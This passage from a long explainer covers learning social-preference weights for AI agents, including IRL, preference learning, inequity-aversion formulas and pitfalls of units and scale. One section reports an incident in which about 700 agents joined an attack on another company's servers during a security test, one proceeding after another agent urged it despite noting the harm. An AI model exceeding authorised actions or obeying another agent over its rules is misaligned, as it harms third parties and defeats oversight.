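This is the softmax formula, in which β (beta) sets how consistent the person's choices are. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and with a very large β they almost always choose the best option.

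Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same formula covers preference labels. With only two options and β = 1, it becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. In a comparison, the researcher shows the person both options, whereas learning from a demonstration requires an assumption about what else the person could have done.

Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person is shown two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates a path around the rug, the robot also learns that the goal is worth reaching, since the person could have gone somewhere else. A demonstration can therefore carry more information than a comparison, but only if the program is right about which alternatives the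 person was choosing between. For example, it would mistake someone for selfish if they never shared because they hadn't noticed that they could.

Even with the right alternatives, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason. The three-round game in which the partner leaves after the first grab is a good illustration. Suppose we see a person share twice and then grab. Here are the returns of all four possible plans for three values of w, with the same discount factor of 0.9 as before:

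| Plan | w = −1 | w = 0 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab at once | 22.00 | 16.00 | 13.00 |
| Share, then grab | 29.80 | 24.40 | 21.70 |
| Share twice, then grab | 36.82 | 31.96 | 29.53 |
| Share three times | 27.10 | 27.10 | 27.10 |

Sharing twice and then grabbing is the best plan in every column, whether the person cares somewhat about the partner (w = 0.5), doesn't care at all (w = 0), or enjoys the partner's losses (w = −1). It is the best plan for any w between −14 and 1.

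People's mistakes can reduce this ambiguity. Under the softmax formula, people make small mistakes more often than large ones. The person with w = 0.5 gives up only 2.43 by sharing in the last round, while the person with w = −1 gives up 9.72, so the first will share more often. With enough demonstrations and a known β, a program could tell the two people apart.

Other ambiguities remain no matter how much data the program has. In the one-round game, for example, Ann might lose 1.5 points of reward for every point of her partner's shortfall, while Ben might lose 0.75 for every point by which he is ahead of his partner. Grabbing leaves the partner 6 points short and the grabber 12 points ahead, so either of them would lose 9 points of reward by grabbing and end up with 7. Ann and Ben would therefore share at the same rate for any given β.

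Suppose the game changes so that grabbing gives 14 to the grabber and 8 to the partner. Grabbing is now worth 14 − 3 = 11 to Ann, which is better than sharing, but only 14 − 4.5 = 9.5 to Ben, which is worse. An agent trained on Ann's behaviour but given Ben's reward function would match her perfectly in the original game but usually make the opposite choice in the new one.

### The three routes side by side

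| | Preference learning | Inverse reinforcement learning | Imported parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer collects | Judgments about pairs of clips or answers | Records of people's behaviour | An estimate from an existing experiment |
| What the designer estimates | Usually a whole reward function | Usually a whole reward function | Nothing new, or one number from existing data |
| Who chooses the functional form | Mostly the training process, if the reward model is a neural network | The designer chooses the features, and training may choose how they combine | The designer |
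| What an outsider can inspect | The labels, and the model's scores on test cases | The behaviour, and the weights if the form is simple | The number, its uncertainty and the original experiment |
| What fails if the model of the human is wrong | The reward model fits the labels by valuing the wrong things | Mistakes and unnoticed options look like preferences | The number measures another motive, and agent training won't correct it |

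An imported parameter is easier for others to check than a large reward model, which has no single number to examine. For example, anyone can look up Mehta and Shah's guilt weight and see how uncertain it is.

This simplicity comes from choosing the functional form in advance. Mehta and Shah decided that the penalty should grow with the partner's shortfall. Their regression counted bad outcomes regardless of size, so it provides no reason to prefer this form to, say, a fixed penalty for every bad outcome. A designer who imports a number still has to resolve the ambiguity between Ann and Ben by assumption.

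Neither preference learning nor IRL requires a large reward model, as the example with a single w showed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues work between the two extremes. They start from a list of named values, learn how well different actions serve each value, and then learn the weight each agent gives each value in a weighted sum. They tested this in simulations of firefighting and route choice. Each weight is as readable as an imported parameter, but is learned from behaviour in the task itself.

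### When an import is someone else's inverse reinforcement learning

Economists have long estimated people's preferences from their choices, a method they call structural estimation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews it alongside IRL and describes the two as approaches to the same fundamental problem. Both assume that people act to maximise an expected total reward and try to recover that reward from people's behaviour.

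They even arrive at the same formula. Economists need to explain why people in apparently identical situations choose differently. They assume that each option has some additional value that the person knows about but the researcher can't see. If these hidden values follow a particular distribution (the extreme value distribution), then

P(action) = exp(Q(action)/σ) / (sum of exp(Q/σ) over all available actions)

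Here Q is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, and σ (sigma) sets how much the hidden values vary. This is the softmax formula with β = 1/σ. The interpretation differs, since many IRL models treat the randomness as something the person prefers, but rewards are ambiguous in both fields.

Economists and IRL researchers differ more in their aims than in their mathematics. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new policy. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their car ownership, then simulated the effect of lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel. IRL researchers usually want to train or guide a system. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps learned a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, which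 improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

Estimating one social weight, w, from a participant's choices is a small IRL problem with one unknown number and single-step decisions. In the earlier five-round example, the partner always lost 6 points when the participant grabbed. A participant who shares when grabbing would gain 8 points, but grabs when it would gain 10, must have a w between 8/6 and 10/6, or roughly 1.33 to 1.67.

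A designer who imports that weight is therefore reusing the result of someone else's IRL rather than doing new IRL. This saves the work of collecting data and fitting a model, but the designer also takes on the experimenter's assumptions about which options people considered, how consistently they chose and what form their concern for others took.

The guilt weight is different because it comes from happiness ratings. Mehta and Shah's regression does not depend on participants maximising anything, so it avoids errors from a wrong model of choice. But the resulting coefficient is harder to use in a reward function because, unlike a weight estimated from choices, it does not describe how people trade their own payoff against a partner's.

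Mehta and Shah could have tried IRL without collecting any new data. The dataset they used also contains the participants' choices between safe payoffs and lotteries. With the earlier notation, where c is the safe payoff, m is the lottery's expected value and s is its half-spread, the softmax formula gives

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (c − m + w × s/2)))

A standard fitting program could estimate β and w from the recorded choices. The reduced need for data that Mehta and Shah describe therefore comes from reusing a public dataset, and isn't a reason to prefer happiness ratings to choices.

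Estimating the extra weight on a partner's losses from choices might have given a very different answer. Risk aversion can look like concern for the partner, so a careful analysis would have to compare choices made for two people with choices made for oneself. Participants in the scanner gambled about as often in both cases, which suggests that the weight could be close to zero, although only the full analysis could show whether it is.

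The alternative that Mehta and Shah want to replace also contains a crude form of IRL. A designer who sweeps over w and keeps the value whose agents best match the human safe rate is inferring a reward weight from human behaviour. This differs from a sweep for the highest task score, which doesn't use human data to set the weight.

### Learning altruism from people playing a game

Two recent studies used IRL to look for social weights directly. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied altruism in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which players cook and deliver onion soup. The participants were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 110 identified as Latino and 190 as White.

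Each participant controlled a chef whose onions were close to the stove. A second chef, secretly controlled by a computer, had to walk much further for onions and regularly asked for help. Participants could pass an onion across a bridge between the two kitchens, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup. In the first 60-second round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per delivered soup, compared with 0.14 for White participants.

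Oliveira and colleagues then cut the recordings from that round into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it down. Only 476 of these ended with the participant sharing the onion. For each group, the researchers trained a neural network to compute a reward from 18 numbers describing the state of the game. To do this, they repeatedly trained an agent on the current reward function, compared how often the agent and the participants reached each state, and adjusted the reward function to reduce the difference.

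The reward function learned from Latino participants gave sharing sequences more reward, relative to cooking sequences, than the one learned from White participants did. The same was true in six new kitchen layouts without further training. This comparison doesn't measure how often the agents shared.

IRL measured how much soup players in each group would give up to pass someone an onion, using the same game the agent had to play. Importing a published altruism weight from a game about money could not easily have provided this trade-off. The designers chose the features by hand, but they didn't have to decide in advance which one would represent altruism.

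There are good reasons not to treat the two reward functions as measurements of two cultures. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues name gender as a possible influence on sharing. Participants within each group also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, while the group averages differed by only 0.10. Participants received money for taking part, not for delivering soups, so they gave up only points when they helped.

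Oliveira and colleagues then designed a second game in which an agent with a larger income decides whether to give money to a poorer one. They set the reward for "other agent has the resource" to the learned value of "other agent has onion", which was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The agent's reward for having the resource itself was 1, and they added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

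The agent with the weight of 0.27 donated more often, but no participants played the donation game, so it isn't clear that people would behave the same way. The researchers chose by hand to treat an onion in one game as money in the other, so the transfer needs the same assumptions as Mehta and Shah's, even though the weights came from IRL. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing whether the two groups of people differ in the donation game.

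### Separating altruism from what people want

Overcooked also shows why a weight on a partner's welfare may not be enough. Suppose that a chef keeps putting onions in a shared pot. She may enjoy cooking, or she may be helping a colleague who does. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate these explanations. With two agents, their reward function is

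agent's reward = own intrinsic reward + λ × partner's intrinsic reward

An agent's intrinsic reward reflects only its own goals. Its altruism, λ (lambda), is the weight it gives its partner's reward relative to its own. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 weights both rewards equally, and one with λ = −1 is rewarded as much for harming its partner as for benefiting itself.

Watching one group of agents generally doesn't reveal their intrinsic rewards, even if we already know every λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching each agent in two groups lets us recover λ exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, provided that the groups lead to different enough situations. A wrong λ can fit the behaviour of one group if errors in the assumed intrinsic rewards compensate for it, but the same errors won't compensate when the agent has different partners. One additional agent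 is enough to form the groups.

They tested the idea with simulated agents in randomly generated three-player games. Their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 from 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Its error was 0.352 with recordings from only one group. Another method had an error of 0.059 with one group, but it assumed the same kind of softmax behaviour that had generated the data, and researchers studying people can't count on having the right model.

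In a small Overcooked kitchen, the simulated chefs were selfish or slightly hostile. Villin and Dimitrakakis learned the chefs' intrinsic rewards from 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each, then built new partners with any λ they chose. With recordings from several groups, these partners behaved almost exactly like partners that knew the true rewards. With an existing IRL method that used only one group, a higher λ didn't make the other chef better off and sometimes made things worse, because the agent put more weight on a wrong estimate of its partner's rewards.

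An imported λ would have had the same problem, because it gives only the weight on the partner's welfare. Mehta and Shah's agents didn't have this problem because their partner's welfare was an amount of money that the designer could observe. In a task where the partner's wishes are unknown, a designer could learn them through IRL or preference labels and take λ from a human experiment. This would be a natural way to combine preference learning and calibration from human data, which Mehta and Shah write "need not compete".

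However, Villin and Dimitrakakis needed a lot of data and strong assumptions to achieve this separation. Their kitchen experiment used a million steps of behaviour from simulated agents in a game with 3,420 states. They also assume that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The second assumption is doubtful for people, who feel guilt more readily towards someone they like.

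## What else has been borrowed from human experiments

Mehta and Shah were not the first to base agents on research about people. Economists and psychologists have formulas for how people weigh other people's payoffs, and AI researchers have used several of them in reward functions. The AI researchers have mostly borrowed the functional form and chosen the weights themselves. Some other researchers hope to borrow the general way the brain organises its basic wants.

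### A formula for disliking inequality

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a model of inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal payoffs. With two players, each player's utility (how good the outcome is for that player) is

utility = own payoff − α × points behind − β × points ahead

The weight α (alpha) sets how much a player minds having less than the other player, and β (beta) sets how much they mind having more. This β is unrelated to the β in the softmax formula. Ben, the imaginary player who lost 0.75 for every point he was ahead, has β = 0.75 and α = 0.

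With N players, the model averages the gaps between player i and everyone else:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is player i's payoff, and each sum runs over all the other players. Taking the maximum with zero limits the first sum to players with higher payoffs than i and the second to players with lower payoffs.

Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, so that being behind hurts more than being ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built the formula into learning agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They described the evidence for Fehr and Schmidt's claim as mixed, so they tried a range of values for both weights. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

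With these weights, the agent still prefers to grab in the one-round game, where sharing gives both players 10 points and grabbing gives the agent 16 and the partner 4. Grabbing puts the agent 12 points ahead, so its utility is 16 − 0.05 × 12 = 15.4, compared with 10 for sharing. The agent would prefer sharing only if β were above 0.5. The same 12-point gap lowers the partner's utility far more, to 4 − 5 × 12 = −56.

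Weights this lopsided can still produce cooperation if the partner can retaliate. In the games Hughes and colleagues used, an agent can pay 1 point to fine another agent 50. If the partner in our example did this, it would have 3 points and the grabber −34. The partner would then be 37 points ahead, and its utility would rise from −56 to 3 − 0.05 × 37 = 1.15, even though both players had lost points. A selfish partner would never pay for the fine in a single round.

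### What the tuned weights were for

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two simple video games where agents collect apples worth 1 point each. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and an area that the agents have picked bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns them no points. Selfish agents did badly in both games.

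A dislike of being behind helped a lot in Harvest. Even one such agent in a group of five could produce a sustainable harvest by fining agents who took too much, although the group lost a huge amount to fines. It didn't help in Cleanup, probably because fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. A dislike of being ahead worked well in Cleanup, because an agent with more apples than the others can reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, which creates apples for everyone else. When all five agents had this motive, two of them regularly did most of the cleaning.

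The penalties also make learning easier. An agent that overharvests gains immediately, while the damage comes much later, so a learning program has trouble connecting the damage to the overharvesting. An inequality penalty comes straight away, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit disappeared.

The best weights therefore depend on the game and on how hard it is to learn. Hughes and colleagues looked for weights that made groups do well, without using human data. Their α of 5 helped these agents cooperate, but it isn't an estimate of how much people dislike having less than others.

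Hughes and colleagues describe the dislike of being ahead as a simplified model of guilt, but it differs from the guilt in Mehta and Shah's reward. If an agent chooses a lottery and both players get the low outcome, Mehta and Shah's agent loses reward because of the partner's shortfall, while an inequity-averse agent loses nothing because the payoffs are equal. If the partner had chosen the lottery and the agent had come out ahead, only the inequity-averse agent would lose reward. A designer looking for a human "guilt" coefficient could easily use one from the wrong formula.

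### Combining altruism with fairness

An inequity-averse agent gets no benefit from its partner's gains unless they make the payoffs more equal. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, wanted agents that value other agents' rewards as well as equality. For two agents with positive payoffs, their formula is

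utility = (s × own payoff^ρ + (1 − s) × other's payoff^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight s sets how selfish the agent is, from 0 (completely selfless) to 1 (completely selfish). The exponent ρ (rho) controls fairness. With ρ = 1, the utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs, and lower values favour equal payoffs. For example, if the agent gets 16, the other gets 4 and s is 0.3, the utility is 7.6 with ρ = 1, 6.9 with ρ = 0.6 and 6.3 with ρ = 0.2. If both get 10, the utility is 10 for all three values of ρ.

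Economists and psychologists also use this formula to model how people treat each other, but Wei and colleagues chose the parameter values by running a sweep rather than taking them from people. They used s = 0.3 in both Cleanup and Harvest, with ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. The change in ρ is hard to reconcile with a fixed human trait, since a person would have no obvious reason to care less about fairness in one game than in the other.

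The tuned agents cooperated well. In a harder version of Cleanup, where cleaning failed half the time, Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents ten times with each method. Both agents regularly cleaned the river in nine of the ten runs with the combined reward, compared with two with inequity aversion alone and none with selfish agents. But when s became very small, making the agents more altruistic, their rewards and shares of the work became much less equal. Wei and colleagues leave finding the best levels of altruism and fairness to future research.

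### Comparing the weights with human giving

Neither group fitted its weights to people, but we can use the dictator game to check how human-like the weights are. In this game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. According to Hughes and colleagues, most people offer between 10% and 50%.

Suppose the dictator has 10 points and follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Giving away one point leaves the dictator with 1 point fewer but reduces the gap between the players by 2, so the dictator's utility changes by 2β − 1. If β is below 0.5, this change is negative and the best choice is to keep everything. If β is above 0.5, the best choice is an even split.

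With the formula of Wei and colleagues, the dictator gives until the ratio of the other's payoff to its own is ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(1 − ρ)). For s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, this ratio is about 2.9. The results for all the tuned weights are:

| Source of the rule | Weights | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | β = 0.05 | 0% |
| Wei and colleagues, Cleanup | s = 0.3, ρ = 0.2 | 74% |
| Wei and colleagues, Harvest | s = 0.3, ρ = 0.6 | 89% |
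| Most people | | 10–50% |

Agents give less than most people do under one rule and far more under the other. Both rules helped agents cooperate, so success in these games is weak evidence of how much people care about one another.

The comparison applies the formulas to a single decision, and the trained agents can behave differently. Players in a video game receive rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that gradually fade. Suppose 90% of the total remains after each step. An agent that eats one apple while nobody else eats any is ahead by 1, then by 0.9, then by 0.81, and so on. These gaps add up to 10, so with β = 0.05 the penalties add up to 0.5, or half the value of the apple. This may help explain why their agents averse to being ahead did give apples away in a video game version of the dictator game.

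The dictator game also shows a limit of the Fehr–Schmidt formula. However accurately β is measured, the formula predicts either an even split or no gift at all. It can't explain why someone would give exactly 20%, except when β = 0.5, where every gift up to half is equally good.

### Altruism and inequality in a trust game

Social value orientation is psychologists' term for how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. In 2020 McKee and colleagues gave learning agents preferences of this kind. According to Wei and colleagues, the study examined how diversity in these preferences affects groups of agents, so it required a range of orientations rather than a single human value.

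*Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making* (Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith, 2022) makes a more direct comparison with people, using a trust game between an investor and a trustee. In each of five turns, the investor receives ten coins and sends any number of them to the trustee, who gets three times as many. The trustee then decides how many to send back. Both can do well if the investor trusts the trustee, but a selfish trustee has no reason to return anything on the last turn.

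Duggins and colleagues recruited 198 people online to play against computer opponents that responded generously to generosity and greedily to greed. Participants earned money for each coin they collected. After the games, 115 said they had tried to get a high score for both players, and 83 said they had tried only to earn as much as possible for themselves. The researchers called the first group prosocial and the second proself.

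They then trained artificial agents against the same opponents with the reward

reward = own coins + wₒ × other's coins − wᵢ × difference in coins

The weight wₒ represents altruism and wᵢ represents inequality aversion. Duggins and colleagues set both weights to zero for proself agents and drew both at random between 0 and 0.5 for each prosocial agent. They used the human data only for comparison, not to set the weights.

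The last turn shows how much this choice could matter. Suppose the investor sends all ten coins, so the trustee has 30. Until both players have 15, each coin the trustee returns lowers its reward by 1, but adds wₒ through altruism and 2wᵢ by narrowing the gap. The trustee therefore does best to return half if wₒ + 2wᵢ is greater than 1 and nothing if it is smaller. If both weights are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.5, a quarter of prosocial agents should return half. If the upper limit were 1, three quarters should do so.

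The trained agents resembled people in some ways. Prosocial participants passed on a larger share of their coins than proself participants, by 15 percentage points on average. Prosocial agents were also more generous than proself ones, but only by 8 points when they learned with a neural network and 3 points when they learned from memories of earlier games. On the trustee's last turn, the gap was larger among agents than among people. Prosocial participants were 16 points less likely than proself participants to keep nearly everything, compared with a gap of 34 points for the neural network agents and 22 for the memory-based ones.

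When Duggins and colleagues compared the full range of choices, the social terms did not give prosocial agents a statistically significant advantage over proself agents in matching prosocial participants.

Part of the problem was how the agents treated greedy opponents. Prosocial participants occasionally invested the maximum, then quickly stopped when they got little back. Prosocial agents kept making small investments, because their reward still counted the opponent's coins. The reward function couldn't reduce wₒ for an opponent who behaved badly. Using human values for the two weights might have improved the match elsewhere, but it probably wouldn't have reproduced the participants' quick withdrawal. The formula would need a term for reciprocity, which Duggins and colleagues suggest as a topic for future work.

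They also planned to fit the weights to individual participants and test whether the fitted weights predicted each person's social value orientation. This would test an imported parameter better than matching one average rate, because it would check the weights person by person.

Oliveira and colleagues came closer to what Mehta and Shah recommend, because they learned the altruism weights for their donation game from people playing Overcooked instead of choosing the weights themselves.

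### Emotions as a starting point for learning values

A designer can use what is known about people to help a program learn values from their behaviour, instead of fixing a weight in advance. A program that uses IRL has to start with assumptions about what people might want, and Sarma and Hay (2016) argue in *Mammalian Value Systems* that neuroscience should supply them. If these assumptions are roughly right, the program needs fewer examples, so it has less opportunity to do harm while it is learning.

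An example with two possible values of w shows the benefit. Suppose people with w = 1.5 share 80% of the time in some game and people with w = 0.5 share 20% of the time. Each time a person shares, the odds that they have the higher weight quadruple. Starting from even odds, the program needs three observations of sharing to raise the probability of the higher weight above 95%. It needs only one if it starts with a 90% probability on the higher weight, and four if it starts with a 90% probability on the lower weight.

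A published coefficient could serve as this kind of starting point if it were precise enough. Mehta and Shah's estimate of 1.118 would hardly help, because its standard error is 7.39. If the estimate is treated as a normal distribution, the odds of w = 1.5 over w = 0.5 are only 1.002 to 1.

Sarma and Hay's proposal is much broader than a single weight. They suggest that human values come from the values we share with other mammals, from human cognition, and from thousands of years of social and cultural development. An AI system could start with the mammalian values and learn the rest by observing people and studying their culture.

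For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay use the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Care, for instance, produces tenderness towards offspring, while panic or grief produces distress when a young animal is separated from its caregiver. Sarma and Hay describe the brain regions associated with each system, most of them deep structures that mammals have in common.

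The list would help a designer decide which motives to include, but not how to trade them off. Two programs could both start with care and fear and still give different estimates of how much danger someone would accept to protect a child. Sarma and Hay expect the program to learn these trade-offs from observation, so they don't need a coefficient, but the program's inferences would still have the ambiguities of IRL.

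These seven systems may also be the wrong starting point. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, point out that researchers strongly disagree about how much of human emotion is innate. Some think emotions come from ancient evolved mechanisms, while others think people construct them largely through social inference. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has questioned the methods and interpretation of studies behind the evolved-mechanism view. If she is right, starting from the seven systems could slow the program down, like the program that began with 90% confidence in the wrong weight.

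Sarma and colleagues therefore propose a joint effort to identify the most important findings about human values and replicate them before AI designers rely on them. The same advice applies to a designer who takes a coefficient from one experiment, because that designer depends even more on the experiment than someone who uses a whole field to choose starting assumptions.

### Rewards modelled on the brain's basic drives

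Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, wants to learn more directly from the brain's reward system. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in *Asterisk*, describes his division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain by Byrnes's estimate and acquires its knowledge during a person's life. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which provide innate drives such as hunger and pain avoidance. The article's author had earlier proposed a similar idea, that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions (rules for scoring performance) to train different parts of the cortex.

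Byrnes compares innate drives to a reward function, which is a small part of an AI system's code but largely determines what the system learns to do. For example, a program that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing becomes good at winning, but it would become good at losing if the designer swapped the two numbers.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with future reinforcement learning agents that could match human intelligence. Simply penalising such an agent for bad behaviour may not work, because the agent is penalised only when it gets caught. Human drives sometimes produce real compassion and respect for social norms, so Byrnes thinks discovering how they do this could help designers write better reward functions. He has some hypotheses, but says they need much more work, including detailed maps of the brain's wiring.

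Unlike Sarma and Hay, he doubts that IRL is a step towards solving the problems that worry him most, though he says he isn't fully confident. One reason is that an agent that builds its own model of the world won't have labels in it for "human" or "what this human wants", so the designer has to find the right part of the model first. He also suspects that the kind of agent he studies wouldn't be compatible with IRL. Even if it were, he isn't convinced that an agent would be much safer if it learned what a particular person wants now and then wanted the same thing.

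The first of these problems would also affect an imported guilt weight used outside a simple game. A household robot, for example, could not use even a precise weight until its designer had found a way for it to identify who its partners are and what counts as a loss to them.

In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), Anthony Zador, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that AI safety researchers should learn from how a small set of wants has lasting control over the much larger cognitive system in a biological brain. Developers train language models mostly on huge amounts of text and reward helpful, harmless behaviour only in a final round. Zador thinks this makes the behaviour a veneer that is easy to strip away.

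Zador's main example is an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm, but carried on after another agent urged it to. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but didn't care. By his definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and cares about the harm when that fact changes what it does.

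By this definition, whether an agent cares can depend on the coefficient w. In the one-round game, an agent with w = 0.5 loses reward for its partner's shortfall but grabs anyway, so it knows about the harm without caring. Zador's argument, like those of Byrnes and of Sarma and Hay, could persuade a designer to give the agent a basic concern for others, but the designer would still have to find a value for w.

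## Units and scale when a fitted number is moved

An experiment on people can produce a value for w, but its units may not match those of w in the agent's reward function. In the sharing game, w is the number of points of its own payoff that the agent would give up to save its partner one point of shortfall. Both amounts are in points, so w is an exchange rate without a unit. A coefficient measured in something else is not such an exchange rate, even if a designer puts it in the same place in the formula.

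### Rescaling everything, or only one term

In the sharing game, multiplying the whole reward by 10 left the agent's choices unchanged. The same holds for any reward function and any positive constant, because every policy's return is multiplied by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. A negative constant would reverse the ranking. Mehta and Shah divide their agents' whole reward by 30, including both their own payoff and the guilt penalty, and this does not affect which lotteries the best policy accepts.

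The scale of the rewards can still affect training, however. Mehta and Shah used PPO, a learning method that usually includes a small bonus for varied behaviour so that the agent keeps exploring. If the rewards grow tenfold and the bonus stays the same, the bonus may have much less influence, and the agent may settle on a policy too early. Mehta and Shah used the same divisor and bonus for all their agents, so this doesn't affect the comparison between agents.

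Multiplying a single term of the reward function can change the best policy. In the five-round version of the sharing game, grabbing always takes 6 points from the partner and gains the agent 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. An agent that weights the partner's loss by w = 0.5 shares only when the gain is 2. If the designer multiplies w alone by 10, the agent shares in every round. A unit error in an imported parameter has the same kind of effect, because it rescales one term and leaves the others unchanged.

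### Why choices reveal only ratios

A weight estimated from people's choices has a scale problem of its own. Suppose a person's reward is

a × own payoff − b × partner's shortfall

If grabbing gains the person g points and costs the partner 6, the softmax formula gives

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (6b − a × g)))

Here β sets how consistently the person chooses. Researchers often call 1/β the temperature, and a higher temperature means more random choices. Since β multiplies everything else, they can estimate the products β × a and β × b from the data, but not β, a and b separately.

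With β = 1, a = 1 and b = 1.5, the person shares 95% of the time when grabbing would gain 6 points, 73% when it would gain 8 and 27% when it would gain 10. A second person with β = 0.1, a = 10 and b = 15 shares at exactly the same rates. A researcher could not tell these two people apart with any amount of choice data, or show that the second cares ten times as much about the partner. The ratio b/a is 1.5 for both people, and it is the part of the estimate that a designer can move.

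Copying a fitted weight without rescaling it can lead to a serious mistake. Suppose someone has the same exchange rate of 1.5 but chooses less consistently, with a = 1, b = 1.5 and β = 0.2. A researcher who sets β to 1 for convenience will estimate a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. If a designer copies the 0.3 into a reward function where the agent's own payoff has a weight of 1, the agent will grab in all five rounds, although the person shares more often than not in four of them. Dividing the estimate of b by the estimate of a gives the correct weight, 1.5.

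Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had to solve this problem to estimate language models' preferences in economic games. Their reward function has weights for money, equality and the environment, and they require the sizes of the three weights to add up to 1. They point out that without a rule like this, the overall size of the weights would be confounded with the precision of the model's decisions. In the example with a = 1 and b = 1.5, the rule gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and β rises from 1 to 2.5 to compensate.

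The environmental weight needed a second convention. Environmental outcomes came from contributions in one game and from changes in a shared resource in another, so their numbers weren't comparable with each other or with money. Abels and colleagues rescaled them so that, at the standard setting, the range of possible environmental outcomes was as wide as the average range of possible earnings. They note that this doesn't make an environmental unit worth as much as a unit of money. Anyone who uses their environmental weight in another reward function must rescale the environmental outcomes there in the same way.

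Moving the ratio but not the temperature also causes a problem when a designer wants an agent to match a human rate. The inconsistent person above shares in about 64% of rounds on average. An agent with the same exchange rate that always takes its best option shares in four rounds out of five, or 80%. A designer who sweeps over w to match the 64% would settle on a value between 1 and 1.33, which gives 60%. The designer would mistake the person's inconsistency for a lower w and so underestimate how much the person cares about the partner. Mehta and Shah's test could have a similar problem, because it compared people who made errors with trained agents that always took the action they rated best.

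### The unit of the guilt weight

Mehta and Shah's guilt weight of 1.118 comes from the regression, where its unit was happiness points per event, on a 100-point scale. Their reward function uses the same number, without conversion, as points of payoff per point of shortfall, so both the numerator and the denominator of the unit are different.

If participants had felt the same but rated their happiness on a scale from 0 to 10, giving proportionally the same answers, every change in rating would have been a tenth as large, and so would every coefficient. The guilt weight would have been 0.112, with a standard error of 0.739, and the p-value would still have been 0.44.

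The agents would have behaved very differently. When the lottery's half-spread is 15, the threshold (the smallest average advantage at which the agent gambles) would have been 0.84 instead of 8.4. In the published results, agents with w = 0 played safe 10.1% of the time, and agents with w = 0.5 did so 15.0% of the time. Linear interpolation between these results gives a safe rate of roughly 11.2% for a weight of 0.112. (The matching digits are a coincidence.) With a human rate of 48.4%, the KL divergence would be about 0.43 instead of the published 0.0012.

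This figure comes from arithmetic on Mehta and Shah's published table, not a new experiment, so newly trained agents might play safe slightly more or less often. A rough figure is enough because the safe rate barely changes between w = 0 and w = 0.5. A scale from 0 to 1,000 would have caused the opposite error. With a weight of 11.18 and a threshold of about 84 points, the agents would almost never have gambled.

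Researchers do use other scales for happiness. Gädeke and colleagues worked in standard deviations of each person's ratings, because some people move the cursor across much more of the scale than others. A designer who took the guilt effect of 0.38 from their simpler regression would be using standard deviations as the unit of happiness:

| Unit of happiness | Number used as w | Threshold when s = 15 | Safe rate | KL divergence |
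|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a 0–100 scale | 1.118 | 8.4 | 0.459 | 0.0012 |
| Points on a 0–10 scale | 0.112 | 0.84 | about 0.11 | about 0.43 |
| Standard deviations | 0.38 | 2.85 | about 0.14 | about 0.34 |

The last row comes from a different regression, so it wouldn't exactly match the first even after conversion. But all three numbers come from the same experiment, and a designer without a rule for converting between them has no reason to prefer one over the others.

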